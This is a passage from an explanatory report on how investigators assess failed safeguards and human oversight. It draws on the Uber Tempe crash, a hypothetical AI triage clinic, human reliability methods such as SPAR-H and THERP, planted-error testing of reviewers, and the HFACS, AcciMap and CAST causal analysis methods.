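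A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed the video of the operator in the Tempe crash.

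Uber's test division had over 1,000 staff but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had a safety manager's duties but no experience in safety management. Nobody was specifically responsible for assessing the risk of removing the second operator while Volvo's automatic emergency braking was also off.

Arizona did not examine Uber's precautions either, because it required no application to test a self-driving car with a person inside. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but did not evaluate the ones it received.

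The pedestrian also had safeguards. Four signs on the central reservation told people not to cross there, although a brick feature beside the road looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that made walking difficult. Tests found methamphetamine in the pedestrian's blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of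 automated vehicle testing as contributing factors.

### Testing whether a safeguard could have worked in time

A safeguard counts as a missed chance only if it could have made a difference. To test this, investigators work out when the danger first became detectable and how long the safeguard needed to detect it and take effect.

To test when the operator could have seen the pedestrian, the police returned to the road four days later at the same hour. An officer in dark clothing stood with a bicycle on the pedestrian's likely route, and another officer, driving the same car at 5 mph, could see the first officer from 637 feet away. When the car's system first detected the pedestrian before the crash, the car was about 350 feet from her and nothing blocked the view. But the car was still finishing a bend, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane, so the NTSB also calculated from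 the point where the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact.

The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. An attentive operator could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. These limits are cautious, because a braking car also takes longer to reach the pedestrian. The operator looked up one second before impact, when the car was roughly 60 feet away and needed about 65 feet to stop even if she had braked instantly. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to stop the car.

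Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have saved the pedestrian. The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it was limited in how quickly it could increase braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Earlier recognition mattered more. When Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

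Volvo simulated its braking system on 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors. The real car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the upper limit for pedestrian braking, when the simulated system would have activated. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing centre, makes the result more credible. On a closed course at the correct speed, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

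It is harder to test whether a second operator would have caught the error, because that person might have been looking at a laptop when the pedestrian appeared. The NTSB also thought a colleague could help by reminding the operator of their duties, and the operator would have found it difficult to stream a programme without the colleague noticing.

Some safeguards work over weeks or years, so investigators can't judge them by the seconds before impact. Regular video reviews could not have stopped the car that night, but they could have exposed a habit of phone use in the preceding months, if the operator had one, which nobody knows. To assess regulation, investigators can compare it with rules elsewhere. Pennsylvania's guidance of July 2018, which the crash had influenced, asked developers testing above 25 mph to provide either a second operator or enhanced training. Uber was testing at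 up to 45 mph in Tempe with one operator, so a similar condition in Arizona would have forced it to reconsider that arrangement.

### Why the list cannot stop at the operator

Uber had already tried to make its operators more careful by banning phones and dismissing nine people for using them. A few weeks after the last recorded check, another operator was watching television at the wheel. Someone who read only the probable cause might miss this history and conclude that Uber needed a more careful operator.

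Each weakness in the other safeguards had made Uber more dependent on the operator. The software left emergencies to her without warning her, Volvo's automatic braking was disabled, she no longer had a colleague in the car, and nobody was checking the video. The NTSB noted that research on monitoring automation for failures consistently shows that "humans are very poor at this task". Her watch over the road was one of the 11 safeguards below, and replacing her would have left the other ten unchanged.

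| Safeguard | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's perception software | Too late | It detected the pedestrian at 5.6 seconds but recognised the danger only at 1.2 |
| Uber's emergency braking | Present but not triggered | The system waited one second, then withheld hard braking because it could no longer prevent the crash |
| Alert to the operator | Too late | It sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
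| Volvo's collision warning and braking | Switched off | Both turned off whenever Uber's system was driving |
| Operator watching the road | Too late | She looked up about one second before impact |
| Second operator | Absent | Uber had removed the position about five months earlier |
| Ban on phones | Triggered but ignored | The rule applied throughout the trip, and the operator broke it |
| Review of cabin video | Present but not triggered | The camera was recording, but supervisors seldom looked without a report of a violation |
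| Company safety management | Absent | Uber's test division had no safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager |
| State approval of testing | Absent | Arizona required no application when a person was in the car |
| Signs against crossing | Triggered but ignored | Four signs prohibited crossing, and the pedestrian crossed |

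## How is the weakness of a safeguard scored?

Safeguards in the same state can differ in how weak they are. A word filter that misses one heart attack in fifty and one that misses half of them could both be described as "present but not triggered." The simplest way to score the weakness is to rate the safeguard on a scale. Analysts can also estimate how often it fails from published error rates, or plant errors and count how many get through.

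### Rating an oversight layer

An analyst can rate an oversight layer under six headings, from 0 (the check could not work) to 4 (no weakness found). The clinic's doctor might get these ratings:

| Heading | What a 4 requires | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the case | Every case reaches the reviewer before the output takes effect | 4 | No rating takes effect until he approves it |
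| Information | The reviewer sees the facts needed to judge the case | 0 | The summary left out the jaw ache |
| Time | The reviewer can examine each case properly | 1 | He had 140 ratings to approve before his shift ended |
| Skill | The reviewer can judge the case and knows where the system tends to go wrong | 3 | He can recognise a heart attack, but nobody told him which messages the system misjudges |
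| Authority | The reviewer can override the system without a penalty | 4 | He can change a rating alone |
| Independence | The reviewer's judgment does not rest on the system's output or on another layer | 1 | He relies on the software's own summary |

The design principles in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggest how strict a 4 should be. Training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and overriding the system should not hurt anyone's career where managers measure throughput. A doctor who may change any rating but gets a warning when he falls behind would score below 4 for authority.

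The doctor's ratings average about 2.2. A layer rated 2 under every heading averages 2.0 and so looks slightly worse, but it would catch some errors of every kind. The doctor, however skilled, would catch almost none of the errors in which the summary dropped the telling symptom, so his lowest rating describes the check better than his average does. The definition from Sterz and colleagues supports this, because a reviewer is effective "if and only if" all four of their conditions hold, which means that plenty of authority cannot make up for not knowing what is wrong.

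The lowest rating is still a crude summary, because some strengths offset some weaknesses. An experienced doctor, for example, needs less time per message. Independence also differs from the other headings, because a reviewer who depends on somebody else's work can still catch errors. The dependence is most harmful when an organisation counts that reviewer as a second check. It is therefore sensible to report all six ratings and use the lowest, excluding independence, as a warning.

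There is no agreed scale for scoring the oversight of AI. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, found no standards that an auditor could easily apply, although European and international bodies were drafting some. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it did in hindsight as the best possible option. In March 2026, Gaube and colleagues still described compliance criteria as hard to put into practice. Their template documents an oversight arrangement but doesn't score it. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

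An analyst who rates oversight today therefore has to write their own scale. Writing it before studying the incident helps, because someone who already knows about the heart attack will be tempted to define "enough time" as more than the doctor had.

### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

Many engineers combine ratings by multiplying them. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing how a product or process could fail, they rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, and the failure with the highest number gets attention first.

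Suppose the clinic rates a missed heart attack 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which multiply to 100. It rates an unnecessarily early appointment for someone with a cold 2, 8 and 7, which multiply to 112. The clinic would therefore deal with the early appointments first.

This happens because the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the ratings treats it as twice as bad. Suppose a simpler scale multiplies two ratings, each low, medium or high. If these labels count as 1, 2 and 3, a weakness rated medium on both scores 4, and a weakness rated high on one and low on the other scores 3. If "high" counts as 5 instead, the second weakness scores 5 and ranks above the first. Both sets of numbers keep the labels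 in order, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice.

### Estimating how often a reviewer fails

Human reliability analysis uses probabilities instead of ratings. Engineers developed it to estimate how often people in nuclear plants would fail at a task. One widely used version, SPAR-H, starts from a nominal error probability of 0.001 for carrying out an action and 0.01 for diagnosing a situation, which is most of what a reviewer of an AI system's output does.

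The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, which are circumstances that make errors more or less likely. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for a normal rating. The values below are for diagnosis and come from the method's manual, NUREG/CR-6883, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005.

| Factor | Worse than normal | Better than normal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate: 10; inadequate: certain failure | Extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
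| Stress | High: 2; extreme: 5 | – |
| Complexity | Moderate: 2; high: 5 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low: 10 | High: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor: 5; incomplete: 20; not available: 50 | Organised by symptom: 0.5 |
| Ergonomics, including the screen | Poor: 10; missing or misleading: 50 | Good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded: 5; unfit: certain failure | – |
| Work processes | Poor: 2 | Good: 0.8 |

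Leaving the clipped summary aside for a moment, the analyst might decide that the doctor's time was barely adequate (10), his stress high (2) and the task moderately complex (2). The product of the multipliers is 40, and 40 times 0.01 gives an error probability of 0.40. When at least three factors are worse than normal, the manual replaces this simple product with an adjusted formula:

HEP = N × P / (N × (P − 1) + 1)

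HEP is the human error probability, N the nominal error probability and P the product of the multipliers. Here HEP is 0.40 / 1.39, or about 0.29.

The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Forty times those odds is 40 to 99, which is 40 errors in 139 attempts, or 0.29. Using odds matters when conditions are bad. If the analyst adds the clipped summary as a misleading display, with a multiplier of 50, P rises to 2,000. Multiplying the probability by P would then give 20, which is impossible for a probability, while the adjusted formula gives 0.95.

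If the available time is rated inadequate or the person is rated unfit for duty, SPAR-H skips the usual calculation and sets the probability of failure at 1, whatever the other ratings are.

### Do nuclear figures apply to AI review?

A serious objection to using SPAR-H's numbers for AI oversight is that they come largely from a method designed for nuclear plants. Swain and Guttmann (1983) set out that method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Control-room operators train together, follow written procedures and respond to alarms. The clinic's doctor works alone through 140 similar decisions, nearly all of them correct, and no alarm sounds for the wrong one. No evidence shows that he would miss 1% of wrong ratings under normal conditions, or that a heavy queue would multiply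 his odds of an error by 10.

The multipliers were poorly documented even in their original field. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) noted that the manual did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, and traced most of them to THERP. The factors also fit AI review imperfectly, because none of the eight directly covers whether a reviewer has the authority to override the system or how much the reviewer has come to trust it.

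Defenders of the method can reply that analysts can still use the numbers to rank weaknesses. A misleading display has a multiplier of 50 and high stress has one of 2. Even if the first were three times too high and the second three times too low, the corrected values would be about 17 and 6, and the display would still be the larger problem. An analyst can rely on a gap that wide, but the same errors would reverse the order of low experience (10) and degraded fitness (5), so a ranking of factors that close together is unreliable.

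An analysis of a plane crash shows the use and limits of such a ranking. In March 2019, a faulty sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 caused flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, by Jafarli and Al-Douri, applied a more recent reliability method, Phoenix, to the five tasks that the pilots' checklist required. It estimated the probability of operating the control column incorrectly at 0.00029, rising to 0.0008 with high stress and degraded attention. The crew failed to trim the aircraft by hand, the task with the highest estimated error probability. They managed the two tasks with the lowest, which were holding the control column and moving the switches that cut power to the trim system.

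This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysts consulted the accident report when choosing the relevant factors. The term "human error probability" is also misleading for trimming by hand. At that speed, the aerodynamic pressure on the trim wheel was too great for the pilots to turn it, so the figure partly measures something no pilot could have done. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave the failures of AI systems themselves to future work.

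### When two reviewers miss the same error

Organisations often respond to a weak check by adding another. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of errors (0.1 × 0.1). This calculation is wrong when the reviewers use the same screen, took the same training course or each assume the other is being careful.

THERP uses five equations, one for each level of dependence between safeguards, to calculate the chance that the second person fails if the first has failed. In these equations, N is the second person's ordinary error rate, which is 10% in this table.

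| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first has missed | With N = 10% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Each equation combines the possibility that the second reviewer works independently with the possibility that they are certain to repeat the first reviewer's mistake. The second possibility has a weight of one in 20 under low dependence, one in seven under moderate dependence and one in two under high dependence. Under high dependence, the second reviewer lets through more than five times as many errors as the simple multiplication gives.

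The analyst judges which level applies, and the level can differ between kinds of error. A nurse working from the doctor's one-line summaries would have been almost completely dependent on the doctor for symptoms the summaries left out, but perhaps nearly independent for a symptom that the summary included and the doctor skimmed past.

The equations also violate the laws of probability unless both people have the same error rate, as Herberger and Boring (2016) proved in *Human Failure Event Dependence*. Suppose the first reviewer misses 50% of errors and the second misses 10%. The equation for high dependence gives a 27.5% chance that both miss an error (0.5 × 0.55), which is impossible because the second reviewer misses only 10% of errors in total.

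Herberger and Boring suggest calculating the largest possible overlap between the failures and placing the levels of dependence between that and independence. In this example, the second reviewer can miss at most 20% of the errors that the first one missed (10% / 50%). High dependence is halfway between that and the independent rate of 10%, so the second reviewer misses 15% of those errors, and both reviewers miss 7.5% of all errors. Herberger and Boring also point out that one failure can make the next less likely, which THERP has no equation for. For example, an operator who fails to start one pump may take more care with the second.

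Their correction is right if the 10% is the second reviewer's miss rate on all the cases in question. It may not hold if the 10% was measured when that reviewer worked alone. A reviewer who relaxes because a colleague has already checked will miss more than 10%, so the joint miss rate could exceed 10%.

### Pairing a person with an AI system

The same problem affects claims that an AI system makes a human check safer. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) criticises a test of laboratory hazard identification whose creators judged AI models unsafe because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that a model that finds 70% of hazards can still help a researcher who finds 80%. The researcher misses 20% and the model misses 30%, so together they miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3) and find 94%.

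That multiplication assumes that the person's misses are independent of the AI system's. Radpour writes that the most dangerous situation is when errors become correlated, for example because people accept wrong AI outputs uncritically, but the calculation leaves this out. THERP's equations can be used to roughly estimate the effect of correlation. In the table below, the AI system checks first and the person knows its result. The first two columns of percentages are Radpour's, and the other two apply THERP's equations for high and complete dependence to the same miss rates.

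| Pairing | Person alone misses | Both miss, independent | Both miss, high dependence | Both miss, complete dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested person, AI that misses 40% | 20% | 8% | 24% | 40% |
| Rested person, AI that misses 30% | 20% | 6% | 18% | 30% |
| Tired person, AI that misses 30% | 50% | 15% | 22.5% | 30% |

Under high dependence, a rested person does worse with the weaker AI system than alone, because they stop finding hazards that the system has not flagged. The better system still helps, but by 2 percentage points instead of 14. A tired person benefits at every level of dependence, because even relying completely on the AI system is better than missing half of the hazards. The value of the pairing therefore depends on how the person behaves when the system raises no alarm, which separate accuracy figures for the person and the system do not measure.

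Radpour argues that an AI system used only as an adviser or auditor makes mistakes largely unrelated to lapses of human attention. This is plausible for lapses caused by tiredness, which does not affect software, but less plausible for those caused by reliance on the system, which can grow the longer the system goes without an obvious mistake. Results from people and the system working together are better evidence. Radpour cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when doctors had AI support. The 12% already includes the effect of any dependence between the doctors and the system. Radpour wants future tests to measure joint detection, the correlation between errors, and how often people act on the system's advice, which are also the figures an investigator needs.

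### Measuring a layer with planted errors

A more direct way to score an oversight layer is to plant known errors in a reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer catches. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe such a test, in which reviewers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Unlike a checklist, the test can show that a trained reviewer with a working stop button still misses most errors. It is also expensive and needs people who know how to run such studies, and its results may not apply to a different workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat it after the software or the staff change.

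*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to this question. Psychologists use the theory to separate sensitivity, which here is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, a general readiness or reluctance to object. The number of errors caught is not enough to separate them, because a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error.

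Suppose the clinic gives three doctors the same 100 ratings, of which 20 are wrong.

| Doctor | Wrong ratings challenged | Correct ratings challenged | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 16 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| C | 10 of 20 | 1 of 80 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The analyst calculates these scores from the shares of wrong ratings (H) and correct ratings (F) that a doctor challenged, using the normal curve to convert each share into a number of standard deviations, written z. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias is c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2. A d′ of zero means the doctor did no better than guessing, and a positive c means the doctor was reluctant to object.

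Doctors A and B have the same catch rate, but B also challenges half of the correct ratings, so an objection from B is weak evidence of an error. Doctor C distinguishes correct ratings from wrong ones as well as A does but still lets half of the errors through. A course on symptoms would not help C, so the investigator should ask what makes C reluctant to challenge ratings, perhaps a rule that a senior colleague must sign every change.

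Recent tests of AI systems that check documents can help in designing such a test, although their catch rates do not apply to people. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in scientific papers, ten per paper, using a list of 62 error types. It found that making good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, for example, it removed the sentence that explained how the main measure was calculated. The clinic would also have to delete text, since a symptom missing from a summary is harder to catch than a false statement. The method did not count false alarms, so it cannot separate sensitivity from bias.

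The errors should also vary in difficulty, because a test with only blatant errors would make many reviewers look better than they are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the three strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest caught under 5% of even the blatant ones.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on the reviewer's access to information. An AI model checked financial drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure, and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' statements. It caught none of the wrong figures without lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The model was the same throughout, so its skill could not explain the differences. A fault in the test could also have distorted the score, because a hidden character in three company names made lookups fail. An investigator who overlooked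 such a fault would blame the reviewer for errors the test caused.

The clinic could use the same approach to find out which weakness matters most. It might show some doctors the full message and others the summary, or give some a short queue and others a long one. If doctors miss 20% of the planted errors with a short queue and 50% with a long one, the odds of a miss rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1. The analyst can then use 4 as the clinic's multiplier for a long queue, instead of the nuclear figure. Giving two reviewers the same planted errors also measures their dependence. If each misses 10 out of 100 and six of those misses are the same, the second reviewer misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed, slightly more than THERP's "high" level.

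Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Doctor A caught 16 of 20 planted errors, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Planting more errors in the same number of ratings would narrow the range but make the test unrealistic, because people are worse at spotting things they rarely find. If the system is normally wrong 2% of the time, a realistic test with 20 errors needs 1,000 ratings. The clinic must also keep planted errors from affecting real patients. A doctor who knows about the test may read more carefully than on an ordinary evening.

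### Which weaknesses mattered in this incident?

A weak safeguard did not necessarily contribute to the incident under investigation. Analysts therefore rate each possible contributing factor on two further questions: how strong is the evidence that it was present, and would the outcome have changed without it? The clinic's factors might look like this:

| Factor | Evidence that it was present | Would the outcome have changed without it? |
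|---|---|---|
| The summary omitted the jaw ache | Strong: a stored copy of the screen | Probably, if the doctor would have recognised the symptoms |
| The filter looked only for "chest pain" | Strong: the filter's settings | Probably, if a longer list had included jaw pain |
| The nurse's post was empty | Strong: staffing records | Possibly, if she had read the full messages |
| The queue held 140 ratings | Strong: the approval log | Only if the doctor could have opened the full message |
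| The doctor was tired | Weak: his own recollection weeks later | Only if the doctor could have opened the full message |

The queue shows why the two questions need separate answers. It certainly existed, and it endangers other patients every evening. But if the doctor could not open the full message, a shorter queue would not have let him read about the jaw ache. In that case, the analyst should report the queue as a weakness that needs fixing but not list it as a cause of this heart attack. Similarly, the one-second braking delay in the Tempe crash was well documented but probably not decisive on its own.

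Testing one factor at a time can also hide a weakness. If the nurse would have worked from the same incomplete summaries as the doctor, filling her post alone would have changed nothing, and the analyst might dismiss the vacancy. But if the summaries had also been complete, she could have caught what the doctor missed by skimming. Analysts therefore need to consider the effect of removing factors together as well as one at a time.

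The answers in the last column are judgments about what would have happened, but a small experiment can support some of them. The investigator could mix the patient's full message into a batch of ordinary ones and give it to ten doctors who have not heard about the case. If eight call it urgent, leaving the jaw ache out of the summary probably made the difference. If only two do, a complete summary might not have helped her, and the investigator has to find out why so many doctors would read those symptoms as routine.

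## How are causes traced beyond the person who missed the error?

Suppose investigators have established that the clinic's doctor approved a wrong rating because the summary on his screen left out the jaw ache. They still have to explain why he was working from a one-line summary. Somebody chose the software, somebody decided that one line was enough, and nobody compared the summaries with what patients had written. The people who made those decisions may not have been there that evening, so investigators need a way to trace causes through the organisation and sometimes beyond it.

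Three methods are well established. HFACS is a list of codes for sorting causes by level, from one person's act up to the organisation's policies. AcciMap is a diagram whose arrows link decisions at different levels, up to government. CAST is a procedure for finding out what each person or organisation in charge believed, and what information would have corrected any false beliefs.

### Sorting causes with HFACS

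The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's Swiss cheese model into a list of categories. Shappell and Wiegmann published it in 2001, initially for aviation. It has four levels:

- unsafe acts, meaning what the person closest to the incident did or failed to do;
- preconditions, such as tiredness, a confusing screen or poor communication;
- supervision, including planning, staffing and the correction of known problems;
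- organisational influences, such as budgets, purchasing, policy and culture.

The U.S. Department of Defense's edition, *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), divides these levels into about 100 codes. Before opening the code list, investigators work out what happened, why it happened and how the causes relate to one another. A team that opens the list too early can spend its time arguing about labels. Investigators then choose a code for each cause and write down the evidence for it. If they struggle to state that evidence, the code probably does not apply.

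Investigators classify the unsafe act as either an error or a known deviation, which is a deliberate departure from a rule. The doctor did not know the rating was wrong, so approving it was an error. If the clinic's policy had told him to open every message and he had chosen not to, that would have been a known deviation, which investigators would code as a workaround, a routine practice or indiscipline. If every doctor at the clinic skipped the full messages, "routine practice" would fit best and would lead investigators to the supervisors who tolerated the habit.

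Investigators might assign the codes below to the clinic's incident if they also found that the clinic had introduced the software without testing what its summaries left out.

| Level | Finding | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | The doctor approved "routine" without the facts he needed | Inadequate real-time risk assessment, which includes decisions made on insufficient information |
| Precondition | The summary omitted the jaw ache | Automated system created a hazardous condition |
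| Precondition | He had 140 ratings to approve | Task saturation, but only if he could have opened the full message with more time |
| Supervision | No manager compared summaries with messages | Failure to identify or correct hazardous conditions |
| Supervision | The nurse's post stayed empty | Failure to provide sufficient staffing |
| Organisational influence | The clinic did not test the summaries before using them | Programme not adequately assessed |

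The empty post belongs in the table even though it did not affect the doctor's decision, because investigators may include conditions that made the harm worse without contributing to the act.

If the jaw ache had been on the screen and the doctor had clicked past it, the investigator might have chosen the code "inattention", whose definition mentions boredom, repetitive work and over-reliance on automation. The U.S. Department of Defense notes that this code rarely applies alone and should come with another precondition or a supervisory or organisational code. Under similar notes for other codes, anyone who codes a reviewer as untrained must look at the supervisors and the training programme, and anyone who codes an equipment fault must look at purchasing and policy. When a person has stopped responding to frequent alarms, the investigator codes a problem with the warning system, which attributes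 the cause to the equipment. These rules make it difficult to finish an analysis that lists only the reviewer's lapse.

HFACS has drawbacks for AI incidents. The analysis starts from a person's act, so the AI system's wrong rating appears only as a condition the doctor worked under. If no person had a decision to make, the analyst has no obvious place to start. The military guidance also encourages investigators to drop contentious codes and focus on those that support corrective action. This keeps an inquiry from stalling, but it could remove the causes that an organisation most wants to dispute.

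### Linking decisions with AcciMap

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced AcciMap in 1997. The standard AcciMap diagram has six levels. From bottom to top, they are equipment and surroundings, the work itself, technical and operational management, company management, regulators and associations, and government. Each box contains a decision, an action, an event or a failure to act. An arrow from one box to another means the first contributed to the second.

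An analyst drawing an AcciMap of the clinic's incident might start with the doctor's approval and work upwards. The one-line summary contributed to the approval. A manager had chosen the short display so that doctors would get through the queue faster, and was under pressure from a health authority's target for same-day replies. What doctors do can also affect decisions higher up the diagram. If doctors working from one-line summaries rarely change a rating, the manager may conclude that the system is accurate and give each doctor a longer queue.

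In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) published an AcciMap of the Tempe crash. They began with an Actor Map, a chart of everyone who shared responsibility for safety, which identified 19 actors. They then asked how each actor's actions or inaction had contributed to the crash. The finished AcciMap contains 39 decisions, actions and events, and they added two levels above government to cover national committees and international influences.

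One line of causes begins with the lack of international or national standards for designing and testing vehicle automation, which left regulation inadequate and Uber without technical guidance on safe interfaces or test procedures. Uber's managers scheduled operators to work alone on eight-hour shifts, and the job included using a tablet, which was a distraction. State politics also contributed, because Arizona's governor encouraged Uber to test in his state after California revoked the registrations of its test cars in a dispute over permits.

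Stanton and colleagues used the map to identify 21 possible recommendations across all eight levels, from new international standards to putting phones in the glovebox. An investigation that stopped at the operator would probably have produced only the recommendation about phones.

No formal rule determines when an arrow belongs in an AcciMap. The analyst can ask whether the later event would have been less likely without the earlier one, but two analysts may answer differently. Stanton and colleagues suggest developing a matrix for linking events and a standard list of factors to make the results more consistent. They also note that the diagram shows decisions better than the reasons behind them. For example, a box might show that a manager chose one-line summaries, but not why this seemed sensible at the time.

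An arrow is also only as reliable as the evidence for it. Working from a preliminary NTSB report and news coverage, the team concluded that the car failed to brake because Uber's engineers had disabled Volvo's automatic braking. The NTSB's final report added that Uber's own software delayed and limited braking, so the diagram would need more boxes.

### Mental models and missing feedback in CAST

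Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), a method in which analysts treat safety as a matter of control. A controller is any person, organisation or piece of software that gives instructions, called control actions, to something else and receives feedback about their effects. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can be a controller, the thing being controlled, or both.

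A controller acts on a mental model, which is its understanding of the situation and of how its actions will change that situation. For software, analysts usually say "process model". Someone with a wrong mental model can make a sensible decision that causes harm. The clinic's doctor may have believed that the summaries contained every important symptom. If nobody told him what later happened to the patients he had marked as routine, his daily work would not have corrected that belief.

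CAST has five steps:

1. Assemble basic information: the losses, the hazard that led to them, the constraint that should have prevented the hazard, and the events.
2. Model the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives.
3. Analyse each component's part in the loss.
4. Identify flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or poor coordination.
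5. Create an improvement programme.

In the third step described in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, the analyst records each controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its mental model, and the context in which it acted. The analyst assumes that people were trying to do reasonable work, and so has to find out why approving the rating made sense to the doctor. Writing that he "should have opened the message" only describes what he did not do.

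*System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists, for a related method, four ways a control action can be unsafe. A controller may fail to act, as when no nurse phoned the patient. It may take an action that is unsafe in the circumstances, as the doctor did when he approved the rating. It may act too early, too late or in the wrong order, as with an appointment the following week. Or it may stop too soon or continue too long, as a manager would by checking summaries only during the software's first month.

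A plane crash that did not involve an AI system shows how far CAST can trace causes beyond the person who missed an error. In 2006, Comair Flight 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The aircraft had no faults, but the runway was too short for it. The tower controller, who was supposed to monitor aircraft on the ground, cleared the flight for take-off while it waited at the wrong runway. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human factors expert, analysed the crash with CAST, and MIT OpenCourseWare uses his work as a teaching example.

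| Who | False belief | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | They were on runway 22, and their chart showed the route correctly | Construction had changed the route, and the two runways looked alike from where they waited |
| Air traffic controller | The aircraft had reached runway 22 | One person was handling both tower and radar on too little sleep, and the runway ends appear to overlap from the tower |
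| Managers of the control tower | Having two controllers was only a preference | Requests for more staff had gone unanswered, and the overtime budget was too small |
| The national air traffic organisation | Its spoken guidance to have two controllers was clear | It did not check whether towers followed the guidance, and nobody reported on controllers' fatigue |
| Airport authority | Meeting federal guidelines made the airport safe, and confused pilots would complain | Three inspections had found full compliance, and the airport had no channel for pilots' reports |

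Nelson's analysis traces causes back to the people who set controller staffing levels and had no way of learning that their guidance had failed. An inquiry into the tower alone might have recommended a more alert controller. The analysis also shows how a warning can get lost between organisations. Comair had received a faxed notice about the airport but left it out of the flight papers, trusting that the crew would hear it on the airport's information broadcast. The tower did not include every local notice in that broadcast.

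The airport made the common mistake of relying on complaints. Pilots might have stayed silent because the signs were clear, or because they were confused and had nobody to tell.

Thomas and colleagues examined clinical decision support, the alerts and rules that advise clinicians, in the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system. They were looking for hazards, not investigating a particular incident, and they found several kinds of broken feedback. Three or four people managed thousands of rules. No group was responsible for monitoring the data about the rules, and some audit data was available only temporarily. Once a rule was in use, nothing formally linked it to the reasons for creating it. The team that maintained the rules received no findings from investigations of patient harm, even when a rule had directly caused the harm. An investigator who blamed a clinician for following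 an outdated rule would overlook that nobody was responsible for the rule.

### Why doctors did not correct a biased health algorithm

At least one published study has also applied CAST to a well-known AI incident. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute analysed case 124 in the AI Incident Database. The case concerns an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

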